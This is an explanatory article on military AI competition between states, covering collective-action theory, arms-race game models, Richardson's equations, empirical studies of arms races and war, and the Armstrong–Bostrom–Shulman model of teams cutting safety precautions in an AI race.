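# Military AI competition between states: what research on collective action and arms races has found

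## Collective action, arms races and military AI

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use to manage supplies, analyse intelligence, choose targets or control weapons that attack without a human operator. The United States, China and other states are competing to develop and field it. Political scientists, economists and AI researchers have studied this competition for more than a decade. Some call it an arms race, while others think the term is misleading. They also ask whether the competition leaves every state worse off than restraint would, and what could lead states to restrain themselves.

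A common definition of an arms race comes from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace, which Paul Scharre quotes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Wallace defined an arms race as "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth" in the military outlays of two or more nations, caused by the rivalry between them. By this definition, a state that doubles its spending on military AI only because its economy has boomed is not in an arms race. Scholars disagree about how fast growth must be to count as abnormal, and they have long used statistics to study whether arms races end in war. Whether a race harms the states that take part is a separate question, which researchers describe in terms taken from the theory of collective action.

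### Collective action and the goods at stake

Collective action is a situation in which the outcome for a group depends on the separate choices of several actors. This includes cases where individual and group interests agree and the actors only need to coordinate. For example, the armies of an alliance may need to settle on one data format so that one country's drone can pass a target's position to another country's artillery. Each army may have a favourite format, but each would rather share any format than be left with its own, and no army gains by leaving the shared format once they have settled on it.

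Two rival states may each have an interest in cutting short the testing of an autonomous weapon to field it first, but if both do so, neither gains a lead and both have a less reliable weapon. Writers on AI call this a race to the bottom on safety, in which competitors cut precautions because each fears being overtaken.

The difficulty of cooperation depends partly on the kind of good at stake. A good is excludable if its owner can keep others from using it, and rivalrous if one party's use leaves less for the rest. Economists use these two properties to define four types of good, which *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with a cross-border oil reserve (private good), a satellite network (club good), ocean fish stocks (common good) and a stable climate (public good). Military AI has goods of all four types.

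| | Rivalrous | Not rivalrous |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: the advanced chips in a military data centre | Club good: target-recognition software that allies share and withhold from everyone else |
| **Not excludable** | Common good: the radio frequencies that opposing drone forces crowd over one battlefield | Public good: a low risk that an AI error starts a war |

Club goods pose the smallest collective action problem, because one member's use does not reduce what is left for the others, and members can exclude anyone who has not paid. Public goods pose a larger one, because a state benefits from a lower risk of accidental war whether or not it has spent anything on safer systems. Each state is therefore tempted to free-ride on the others' spending, and if enough states do, all of them get less safety than they would have been willing to pay for.

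Safety research yields knowledge that many can use at once, but military uses complicate sharing it. Blomquist and colleagues point out that safety and capability are often entangled, so governments may keep safety tools to themselves to preserve a technological lead. For example, a method that makes an autonomous weapon more predictable also makes it a better weapon, so a government that has such a method may well classify it.

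The number of actors a result depends on also matters. In *Why cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett distinguishes three kinds of global goods: those one state can supply alone, those that depend on the combined efforts of all states, and those that depend on whichever state contributes least. A single well-funded government could develop and publish a sound way to test autonomous weapons, and every army would benefit. Keeping the design of a cheap autonomous weapon away from terrorist groups is much harder, since one careless state can undo the work of all the others. Barrett also gives a chapter to mutual restraint, meaning agreements on what states ought not to do. Most proposals to limit military AI are of this kind and need the consent of every state able to break them.

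Mancur Olson, whose 1965 book founded the modern theory of collective action, used the term "privileged group" for actors who gain so much from a public good that they will supply it whatever others do. Great powers might be such actors in AI safety. Blomquist and colleagues are wary of relying on this, because a great power acting alone may write standards that mainly protect its own lead, and its actions may set off more racing.

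### Two games: the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Most formal work on AI races starts from one of two simple games. In both, two states, A and B, each choose whether to restrain or accelerate their military AI without knowing the other's choice. The tables below rank the outcomes for each state from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's number first. The rankings come from the political scientist Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which applied them to states deciding whether to arm.

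**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B restrains | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A accelerates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If state B restrains, state A gets 4 by accelerating and 3 by restraining. If B accelerates, A gets 2 by accelerating and 1 by restraining. A therefore does better by accelerating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both accelerate and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get if both restrained. Mutual acceleration is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither state gains by changing its own choice alone.

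**Trust dilemma**

| | B restrains | B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A accelerates** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The trust dilemma is also known as the stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau. If all the hunters keep to their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each state likes mutual restraint best, so A restrains if it expects B to do the same. But restraining alone is the worst outcome, so A accelerates if it expects B to accelerate. The game therefore has two equilibria, mutual restraint (4, 4) and mutual acceleration (2, 2), and the states' expectations of each other decide which they reach.

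Two states may end up accelerating in either game, so an observer cannot tell from their acceleration which game they are playing. But the remedies differ, for reasons that simple arithmetic shows. Treat the numbers as amounts of value, and let *p* be the probability A assigns to B restraining.

- In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* to A, and acceleration is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*. Acceleration is ahead by 1 at every value of *p*.
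- In the trust dilemma, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, and acceleration is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is ahead whenever *p* is above one half.

Reassurance can therefore solve a trust dilemma by raising *p* past the threshold. Jervis suggests inspection, or breaking one large bargain into a series of small ones so that each side can check at little risk that the other keeps its word. The threshold is higher when restraining alone does more damage. If that outcome is worth −3 to A instead of 1, A needs to be more than five-sixths sure that B will restrain itself before A does the same. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drives states to arm more strongly than anything else does, and he concluded that states that can survive being cheated find it easier to cooperate.

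None of this helps in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because even a state that is certain of its rival's restraint does better by accelerating. Someone must therefore change the payoffs, and imposing a penalty of 2 on acceleration would be enough. If A accelerated, it would then get 2 instead of 4 against a restrained rival and 0 instead of 2 against an accelerating one, so restraint would be better in both cases.

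Mutual restraint can also be sustained if the game is repeated. Suppose the two states face the same choice every year, and each will respond to a single acceleration by the other by accelerating in every later year. A state that accelerates first gets 4 that year and 2 in each year after, whereas it would get 3 every year if both kept restraining. Restraint is therefore worthwhile if the state gives next year's result at least half the weight of this year's. This holds only while each side expects the other to keep restraining, which is why Jervis could analyse the endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma in much the same terms as the stag hunt. It also assumes that each side can see what the other has done, which is a large assumption for software.

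Jervis also describes a game of Chicken, in which mutual acceleration is the worst outcome for both sides, worse even than restraining alone. A state that expects its rival to press on is better off giving way, so each tries to convince the other that it will never back down. Making a race look catastrophic therefore does not guarantee cooperation, because the more stubborn side can use the threat of a race to make the other yield.

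Which game-theory model fits the great powers' competition over military AI depends on how much each government would value an uncontested lead, and nobody can infer that from budgets or speeches. Governments may not see their own situation clearly either. Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards the Persian-Afghan border, where Russia might build one too. Its author considered what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, but never considered the case in which neither did. The author concluded that Britain should build, because spending a good deal of money to end up no better off was still much better than letting Russia build alone.

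### The security dilemma

Both games take the states' preferences as given, but Jervis also offered an explanation for the fear behind them. In his definition, the security dilemma arises because many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. States seldom have an option as harmless as putting bars on a house's windows. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that strong also threatened any country with a coast to raid or colonies to cut off. Even two governments that want only to keep what they have can therefore frighten each other into an arms race.

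One of Jervis's examples applies almost unchanged to AI. A navy that can hunt submarines to protect its merchant ships can also threaten the submarines that carry a rival's nuclear missiles, which the rival counts on to survive a first strike. Software that improved submarine detection by searching sonar data would make shipping safer but weaken the rival's deterrent, and the rival could not tell from the software which purpose its owner intended.

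Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. He combined these two factors into four "worlds".

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely, and so are first strikes in a crisis | The dilemma exists, but states can often all be fairly secure |
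| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states can arm differently and get warning | Doubly stable |

Offensive and defensive uses of military AI seem hard to tell apart. The program that recognises an incoming aircraft for an air-defence battery is closely related to the one that finds a target for an attack drone, and the two look the same to an outside observer. Whether AI favours attack or defence is much less clear, and probably depends on the use.

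States' beliefs about each other matter as much as their military equipment. Jervis describes officials who do not see the security dilemma at all. Sure that their own arms are harmless, they take the other side's objections as proof of bad intent. His example is the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, who told a Senate committee in 1949 that any nation which thought the new NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the proverb about the guilty fleeing when no man pursues. Jervis was equally worried about the opposite error. British leaders in the 1930s thought Germany was insecure and, anxious not to provoke it, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. The security dilemma describes states that want to keep the status quo, and a government may be wrong to assume that its rival is one of them.

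### AI as a general-purpose technology

Arms race theory developed around battleships and missiles, which have almost no civilian use, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy as well as in war. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), an early commentary on this point from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine. It forecasts many AI arms races among many countries, rather than a single contest between the United States and China, with a blurry line between civilian and military work. A later CNAS report (2021) argues that each of AI's many military applications could make war more or less likely, so a verdict on "military AI" as a whole means little.

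General-purpose technologies have often shifted military power without being intended as weapons. OpenAI gives the example of the marine chronometer, an instrument for commercial navigation. It let ships determine their longitude precisely, which soon brought countries that had been out of reach within range of European navies.

In the games above, the civilian value of AI makes restraint less attractive. Suppose that holding back on military AI also slowed civilian AI, and that the civilian gain from accelerating was 1.5. In the trust dilemma, the payoff from racing ahead of a restrained rival would then rise from 3 to 4.5, which is more than the 4 from mutual restraint. The payoff from mutual acceleration would rise to 3.5, which is still less than 4. This turns the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, which reassurance can't solve. A limit on one type of weapon would slow civilian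 growth very little and leave the original payoffs roughly unchanged, which is a reason to expect narrow agreements to be easier than broad ones.

### What de Neufville and Baum found in 2021

*Collective action on artificial intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021) introduces the theory of collective action and uses it to review what others have written about AI. De Neufville and Baum found this literature sizable but scattered. Their main criticism was that most of it was poorly grounded in the social science of collective action, although social scientists had studied such problems for decades.

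Much of the research covered in the review concerns AI races, which it divides into near-term and long-term. Near-term races include competition between companies as well as between armed forces. Long-term races are races to build advanced AI, such as superintelligence, which would greatly exceed human performance in almost every field. In a summary of the review for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, de Neufville (2021) says the near-term work focuses particularly on military applications, and does not mention companies in that context. Competition between companies has remained less studied.

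The two authors did not treat racing as bad in itself. Another summary of their paper, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a race might bring useful AI sooner. Racing becomes dangerous when the racers' interest in speed conflicts with the general interest in safe and beneficial AI. The two authors also thought near-term races could affect how advanced AI develops later, but researchers still tend to study the two time scales separately. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, complain that AI researchers often concentrate on superintelligence when regulating military AI is a pressing concern now, with arms manufacturers already forming partnerships with AI companies.

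De Neufville and Baum drew three remedies from the older literature: government regulation, private markets, and self-organization by the community concerned. They expected no single remedy to address every problem and recommended a mixture. Their paper reviews other people's arguments, so it does not measure how well any of the remedies works.

Fewer solutions seem to be available when the actors are states. A government can order a company to test its product and fine it if it does not, but no higher authority can do this to the United States or China. Jervis began his article from this lack of an international sovereign. Barrett (1999) writes that in a prisoner's dilemma played once, decentralization is "fatal to the collective good". Governments can still regulate the companies in their own countries, including those that sell to their armies, but each does so while considering what its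 rival's companies may do.

Markets also provide little incentive to make weapons safer, because an army pays for what a weapon does for its own side and has no reason to pay extra to lower the risk to its adversary.

That leaves self-organization, which among states means treaties, inspections and customary restraint. It has worked between enemies before. CNAS cites the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, through which the United States and the Soviet Union tried to avoid miscalculation between their forces. No outside authority enforced the agreement, but each navy had a reason to comply because the other could stop complying in response.

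## What research on earlier arms races found, 1935 to 2025

A rival's ability to respond can sustain an agreement, as it did with the two navies, but responses can also increase both sides' spending. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, was among the first to describe this process mathematically. He started during the First World War, while serving in the Friends' Ambulance Unit, and returned to the subject in the journal *Nature* in 1935. His work on war reached a wide audience only in 1960, seven years after his death, through the book *Arms and Insecurity*.

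Richardson's idea was close to a common explanation of the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, cites Lord Grey, Foreign Secretary when Britain entered that war, who later wrote that great armaments lead inevitably to war and that arms on one side make arms on the other necessary. Richardson's equations describe how one side's arms lead to the other's. Researchers took decades longer to test the separate question of whether arms races lead to war.

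### Richardson's two equations

Suppose that countries A and B have arms levels *x* and *y*. Richardson assumed that these change over time as follows:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left-hand side of each equation is the speed at which a country's arms are growing. For country A, three terms determine it:

- *ky* is A's reaction to its rival. The more arms B has, the faster A builds, and *k* is the strength of the reaction.
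- −*ax* is fatigue. The more arms A already has, the more their cost holds back further building.
- *g* is grievance, a constant push that would make A arm even if B had no arms at all, such as a claim to lost territory.

If two identical countries have fatigue and grievance both equal to 1, and each reacts to the other with a strength of 0.5, their arms levels, *x* and *y*, stop changing when 0.5*y* − *x* + 1 = 0. Since the countries are identical, *x* equals *y*, so both levels are 2. Both countries build when they are below that level and cut back when they are above it.

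Now raise the reaction to 1.2. The same calculation gives a balance point of −5, which no country can reach. At every level from zero upwards, reaction and grievance together outweigh fatigue, so both countries keep building, and they build faster the more they have. If both start with no arms, their levels develop like this (the units are arbitrary):

| Time | Each country's arms, reaction 0.5 | Each country's arms, reaction 1.2 |
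|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 31.9 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 268 |

Whether a race settles depends on how strong the reactions are compared with the fatigue. If A adds one unit of arms, B will eventually add *l*/*b* units in response, and A will then add *k*/*a* units for each of those, which makes *kl*/*ab* units. The race settles if *kl* is smaller than *ab*, because each round of responses is then smaller than the last. If *kl* is larger, the rounds keep growing and the race never settles. For example, if each side adds 0.5 units for every unit the other adds, one extra unit from A leads A to add another 0.25 units in the next round and about 0.06 in the one after. If each side adds 1.2 units instead, A adds 1.44 units and then about 2.07.

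Stability depends only on the product of the two countries' reaction strengths, so one country's overreaction does not make a race unstable by itself. If A's reaction strength is 2 and B's is 0.4, the product is 0.8 and arms settle, though at the high levels of 15 for A and 7 for B.

Grievances change the level at which arms settle but can't make a stable race unstable. With reactions of 0.5, doubling both grievances raises the final level from 2 to 4. In an unstable race, however, grievances can affect whether arms rise or fall. With reactions of 1.2 and a grievance of −1 on both sides (a negative grievance represents goodwill), the balance point is 5. Two countries that start slightly below 5 disarm completely, and two that start slightly above it arm without limit. Richardson believed that the European powers had been in balance in 1907 and 1908, and that a slightly weaker race might have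 spared them the First World War, though few historians would go that far. He also thought that trade could offset the threat from arms, but he calculated that stopping the race of the 1930s this way would have required trade to grow two and a half times as fast as it collapsed after 1929.

Richardson's equations are hard to test. He fitted them to the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, and took its exponential growth as support for his model. But as Smith points out, spending can also grow exponentially because each country's own arms industry is pushing it up, or because both countries are arming against a third. Results also depend on what researchers measure, which exchange rate they use and how long they assume a country takes to react. Most surveys of this work find little evidence of stable equations of Richardson's type. Military spending by India and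 Pakistan did fit an action-reaction pattern from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

Richardson's model also does not include a decision to go to war. One critic suggested to him that limitless growth in armaments should lead to bankruptcy, not war. Richardson answered that no state was known to have gone bankrupt through an arms race, which is true but does not explain when a race would turn into a war.

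### When arming is the better choice

Richardson called his equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) considered what a government should do if it does stop to think. He judges a build-up by whether it is the state's best available way to achieve security and protect its other vital interests. If it is, arming is rational even if the rival arms in return or war follows, because restraint would have been more dangerous. If the state had a better option, the build-up is "suboptimal" and makes the state less secure than it needed to be.

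*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* departs from the usual reading of the security dilemma by tracing the harm to how a rival responds when it becomes less secure. The rival's insecurity is not obviously bad for the other state, since a rival that feels weaker may be easier to deter. But the rival may then restore the old balance at great expense to both sides, or the two may end up with a worse kind of war. For example, Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more as a result, and neither side gained much military advantage.

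In an article for GW Research (2011), a magazine of George Washington University, Glaser sets out what a state should consider before it decides:

- its own motives, meaning whether it wants only to be secure or also wants to expand;
- its power compared with its rival's, which affects whether it could win a race;
- how easy it is to defend itself, which depends on such things as distance, oceans and nuclear weapons;
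- what it knows about whether the rival wants security or expansion.

Restraint serves a state best when its rival probably wants only security and defence is easy enough that the state could survive if the rival cheated. If the rival also holds back, it gives evidence of its peaceful intentions, which makes further restraint easier. Arming makes more sense when attack is easy, the rival is probably expansionist and the state has the resources to keep up.

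By this standard, Glaser judged three large build-ups mistakes: Germany's naval race against Britain in the early twentieth century, Japan's naval competition with the United States from the 1930s, and the American decision to build missiles with multiple warheads from the 1970s. Each left the state less secure than an available alternative would have. In a German-language review of *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Pankratz notes that Glaser found nearly all the states in his case studies had armed against their own interests. Pankratz doubts how far these cases can guide policy, since they involve great powers of similar strength and offer little to small states. Such judgments also depend on a historian's view of what would have happened if the government had chosen differently, which nobody can check.

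Glaser applied the same reasoning to the United States and China in 2011. He was fairly optimistic, because the Pacific Ocean and nuclear weapons give both countries a large defensive advantage. He thought Taiwan was the most dangerous issue between them, and warned that overreacting to China's military growth could set off the spiral both should want to avoid.

Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, built a model in which governments choose whether to arm and whether to attack. He observed that states in Richardson's model make no choices, and that states in a prisoner's dilemma choose whether to arm but can never use their weapons. In the simplest version of Fearon's model, two equal states each decide in every period whether to add one unit to their stock of arms. Once each state has seen what the other built, it may attack. An attacker wins if it has at least *m* times as many arms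 as the defender.

If conquest is valuable enough compared with the cost of arms, both states build until neither could win by adding one unit while the other stood still. Suppose an attacker needs a two-to-one advantage. When each state has one unit, a state that builds alone gets its two-to-one advantage and wins. When each has two units, building alone gives only three to two, which is not enough, so both can safely stop. Fearon's formula for the stopping point, the smallest whole number greater than 1/(*m* − 1), gives these results:

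| Advantage an attacker needs (*m*) | Arms level at which both states stop |
|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 to 1 | 3 |
| 1.1 to 1 | 11 |
| 1 to 1 | They never stop |

In this model an arms race can therefore end peacefully, with each side's arsenal deterring the other. The race lasts longer when attacking is easier. It also lasts longer when states can build a lot before their rivals notice, so monitoring is valuable even to states that don't intend to disarm. But in a version of the model where the outcome of a war is uncertain, the states may fight at once, because building up to the stable level of arms would leave them worse off than a war they have an even chance of winning.

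*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that states can become better off as attack becomes easier. It also uses a model of two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. In this model, states do best when defence has a strong advantage, because they can then deter attack cheaply. As attack becomes easier, their welfare first falls and then rises, so they do worst somewhere in the middle.

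### The dispute over whether arms races lead to war

These models show how a race might end in war or in a stable peace, but not how often either happens. Michael Wallace tried to count how often each did, and he defined an arms race by abnormal growth in military spending. According to *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, he took growth of 4 to 5% a year, after inflation, as historically normal, while growth in an arms race was above 10% and sometimes as high as 20 to 25%. A budget doubles in about 16 years at 4.5% annual growth, in about seven at 10%, and in about three at 25%. Wallace also required the two states to have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign and defence policies, so a great power and a small neighbour could not be in an arms race.

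In 1979 Wallace published a study of 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each dispute, he multiplied the two sides' smoothed growth rates in military spending over the preceding years and counted a high product as an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71. Wallace concluded that arms races were at the very least an important early warning of war, and he drew lessons for the debate over the SALT II nuclear arms treaty.

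Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, tried to replicate this with disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970 and got a very different result. Only 3 of the 12 disputes (25%) that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and 10 of the 13 wars (almost 77%) had no such build-up before them.

Wallace's index multiplied the two states' growth rates, which could make a one-sided build-up look like a race. If one state's spending grows by 20% a year and its rival's by a normal 5%, the product is 100, the same as for two states that both grow by 10%. Wallace had not published his measurements in enough detail for Diehl to reproduce them, and Diehl counted only build-ups in which both sides took part.

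The other main reason is that Wallace split each world war into pairs of opponents and counted each pair as a separate case. A war between three allies and two enemies becomes six cases, all of which may follow the same few years of rearmament. Most of Wallace's 23 cases of war came from the two world wars. He also counted some pairs that began fighting after a world war had started, such as the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945. We can learn little from their earlier arms spending about why that war broke out.

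Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to resolve the disagreement by combining different measures of arms races with different lists of disputes. In every combination, arms races were positively and statistically significantly linked to war. Removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. The table shows how much the size of the link varies across Wallace's result and one version of each of the later two.

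| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Diehl's percentages also suggest that arms races are dangerous, but with only 12 arms races, a gap that large would appear by chance about three times in ten. Sample's percentages are similar and her dataset is three times as large, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for her result.

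Sample also found that in many of the arms races Wallace and Diehl had counted as ending peacefully, the two countries fought each other within five years. In the earlier counts, a crisis that passed without fighting in 1938 would be evidence against a link between arms races and war even if the same two countries went to war in 1939. This criticism is fair, but a longer period gives every pair of countries more time to go to war, so the five-year finding is informative only when compared with pairs that did not race.

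By this point it was fairly clear that Wallace's 82% was much too high. Disputes that follow a mutual build-up do become wars more often than others, perhaps two or three times as often, but most of them end without war. Many wars also begin without an arms race. Richardson had noted that historians mention one before only 10 of the 84 wars fought between 1820 and 1929. The counts could not show whether the arms races had caused any of the wars. They also mostly covered a world without nuclear weapons, since 129 of the years in Diehl's sample fall before 1945.

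### Selection, rivalry and the problem of cause

In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) replied to Sample that researchers should find out whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious, instead of arguing over whether it exists. An arms race might lead to war directly, by persuading one side to attack before it falls behind, or indirectly, for example by bringing hardliners to power who then handle a crisis badly. Or the link might be spurious, because a dispute over territory leads the same two countries both to arm and to fight. Crescenzi and Diehl wanted studies that considered several causes at once, included minor powers and relied less on military spending as a measure.

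The choice of cases could also make the findings misleading. Wallace, Diehl and Sample all started from disputes, so their data left out any arms race that deterred both sides from starting a dispute.

| | Pairs that race | Pairs that do not race |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 100 | 100 |
| Pairs that have a dispute | 20 | 60 |
| Disputes that become wars | 5 (25%) | 6 (10%) |

The pairs that raced fought slightly fewer wars, because racing prevented most of their disputes. The disputes that remained were between the most determined opponents, so a researcher who looked only at disputes would wrongly conclude that racing more than doubles the danger of war.

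Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) looked for arms races among pairs of strategic rivals, countries that see each other as threats, whether or not they had a dispute. They still found that arms races went together with more disputes and more wars, which counts against the idea that earlier studies had missed arms races that deterred disputes. But some rivalries are much more bitter than others, and the most bitter ones probably produce both the fastest build-ups and the most wars. Rider, Findley and Diehl (2011) therefore examined arms races as one part of a rivalry's development. Researchers still disagree about whether an arms race adds to the danger of war or is only a symptom of it.

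Expectations create a similar problem. A government that thinks war is coming will arm for it, so spending rises before wars even if the spending does nothing to cause them. Glaser's distinction makes the cause even harder to identify. If a state arms because its situation really is dangerous, and a war follows, the danger may explain both. To blame the arms race, researchers would have to show that the state had a safer option, which they can't do by counting wars.

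The largest recent study of military spending in general is *Military Spending and War* (2025), in which Benmelech and Monteiro combined data on 161 countries and 299 armed conflicts over 75 years. They compared each country with itself at other times, which removes the effect of permanent features such as a hostile neighbour, and accounted for whether the country was already in a conflict. They found no significant link between a rise in spending and conflict in the short run. Ten years after a 12% rise in spending, a country was about 2% less likely to be in a conflict. This effect is small, since countries in the data were in conflict 26% of the time and the rise would reduce that to about 25.5%.

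Governments often arm because they expect war, so spending may be more conducive to peace than these figures suggest. Benmelech and Monteiro therefore read their results as modest support for deterrence. However, when they used only data from before the late 1990s, higher spending was linked to more conflict in the short run, so the average partly reflects the years since the Cold War. Higher spending also went with less conflict in democracies but slightly more in autocracies. When wars did occur, battle deaths per year were 1.8% higher for every 12% increase in the participants' combined spending.

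The evidence is weaker for rivalry between great powers. The long-run decline came entirely from conflicts between governments and groups such as rebels, and spending had no discernible effect on conflicts between states. Benmelech and Monteiro also studied pairs of countries and found no significant effect on direct conflict. When they included indirect conflict, such as supporting the other country's enemies, an 11% rise in the pair's joint spending was associated with a fall of about 5% in the likelihood of conflict ten years later. The analysis of pairs covers at most 61 conflicts.

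They also did not test arms races as Wallace defined them. Spending in their data rose or fell by an average of 12% a year, so a single year of growth above Wallace's 10% is not unusual. To count as a race, that growth would have to continue for several years on both sides. Their measure for pairs adds the two countries' spending together, so it rises in the same way whether both countries are arming or only one.

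## The first model of an AI race and the first warnings, 2013 to 2018

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman presented the first formal model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and published a journal version in 2016. They asked how much safety competitors would give up to be the first to build a very powerful AI, whereas Richardson and Fearon had modeled rivals that compete by building more arms. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits the paper with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken incentives for safety.

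### How the model works

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The model does not specify whether a team is a company, a laboratory or a state. Two numbers describe each team:

- Capability, *c*, is how good the team is at building AI. The model draws it at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, with every value equally likely.
- Safety, *s*, is the level of precautions the team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

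A team's score is *c* − *s*, so taking more precautions lowers it. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losing teams' precautions do not affect the outcome.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

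The maximum capability, *µ*, determines how much a team can gain by dropping precautions. If *µ* is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as rising from the lowest capability to the highest. If *µ* is 10, dropping them helps only a tenth as much as that rise, and capability decides most races.

### A race between two teams

Suppose two teams, A and B, are racing, enmity and *µ* are both 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each team then cares only about its chance of a safe win, in which it finishes first and its AI works. If both take full precautions, each has a 50% chance of a safe win. If A cuts its safety to 0.9 while B keeps full precautions, A's chance of finishing first rises to about 60% and its chance of a safe win to about 54%, so A has a reason to cut safety, and B has the same reason.

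The cuts stop when both teams reach 0.5. If A went down to 0.4, it would again finish first about 60% of the time, but its chance of a safe win would fall from 25% to about 24%. At the 0.5 equilibrium, the probability of disaster is 50%. Each team has half the chance of a safe win that it had when both were careful, so, as in the prisoner's dilemma, each team's best choice leaves both worse off.

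The general formula comes from the same comparison. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and a win is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by *ε* when the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n* with *n* teams. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ*/(*en*) is greater than 1, the teams take full precautions.

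Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. Suppose A's capability turns out to be 0.8 and B's 0.6. A wins in all three conditions, but with very different precautions:

- If neither team knows any capability, both choose 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50%.
- If each knows only its own, each chooses a safety level of half its capability. A therefore chooses 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 60%.
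- If both know both, A can afford a safety level of only 0.2, the size of its lead. With any more, B could overtake it by dropping nearly all of its own precautions. The probability of disaster is 80%.

Lower enmity would make the last case safer. With an enmity of 0.5, A could raise its safety to 0.4. B could still overtake by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, which would give it about a 20% chance of getting 1. But if B lets A win, it has a 40% chance of getting 0.5, which is worth just as much.

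These figures are for one pair of capabilities. The following probabilities of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, are averages over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Teams | Enmity | *µ* | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
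| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

### Why enmity, numbers and knowledge raise the risk

Enmity raises the risk in all three conditions, because it makes losing worse without making an unsafe win any more costly.

The effect of extra teams depends on what the teams know. When they know nothing, each of five teams has only a 20% chance of winning, so each has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. When they know everything, the leader's precautions depend on its lead over the runner-up, which is usually smaller when there are more teams. If *µ* is 1, the average lead is a third for two teams and a sixth for five. But when each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams then take large risks, and the winner among many teams is seldom weak. If enmity is 0.5 and *µ* is 5, going from two teams to five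 lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%.

A team that knows it is weak has little reason to be careful, since it would seldom win if it took precautions. Knowing rivals' capabilities is dangerous mainly in a close race. If B's capability were 0.1 instead of 0.6, A could take precautions of 0.7 and still be sure of winning.

Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that the danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. Their results only partly support this. Complete ignorance is never more dangerous than knowing only one's own capability or knowing everyone's, but when enmity and *µ* are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own (third and fifth rows of the table). Later models further revised the result on information.

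The result does not necessarily count against Jervis's advice that rivals should inspect each other, because the information in this model is only about capability. An inspector could also find out what precautions a rival is taking. Teams in the model could not use that knowledge, because they choose their precautions once and cannot respond to anyone else's.

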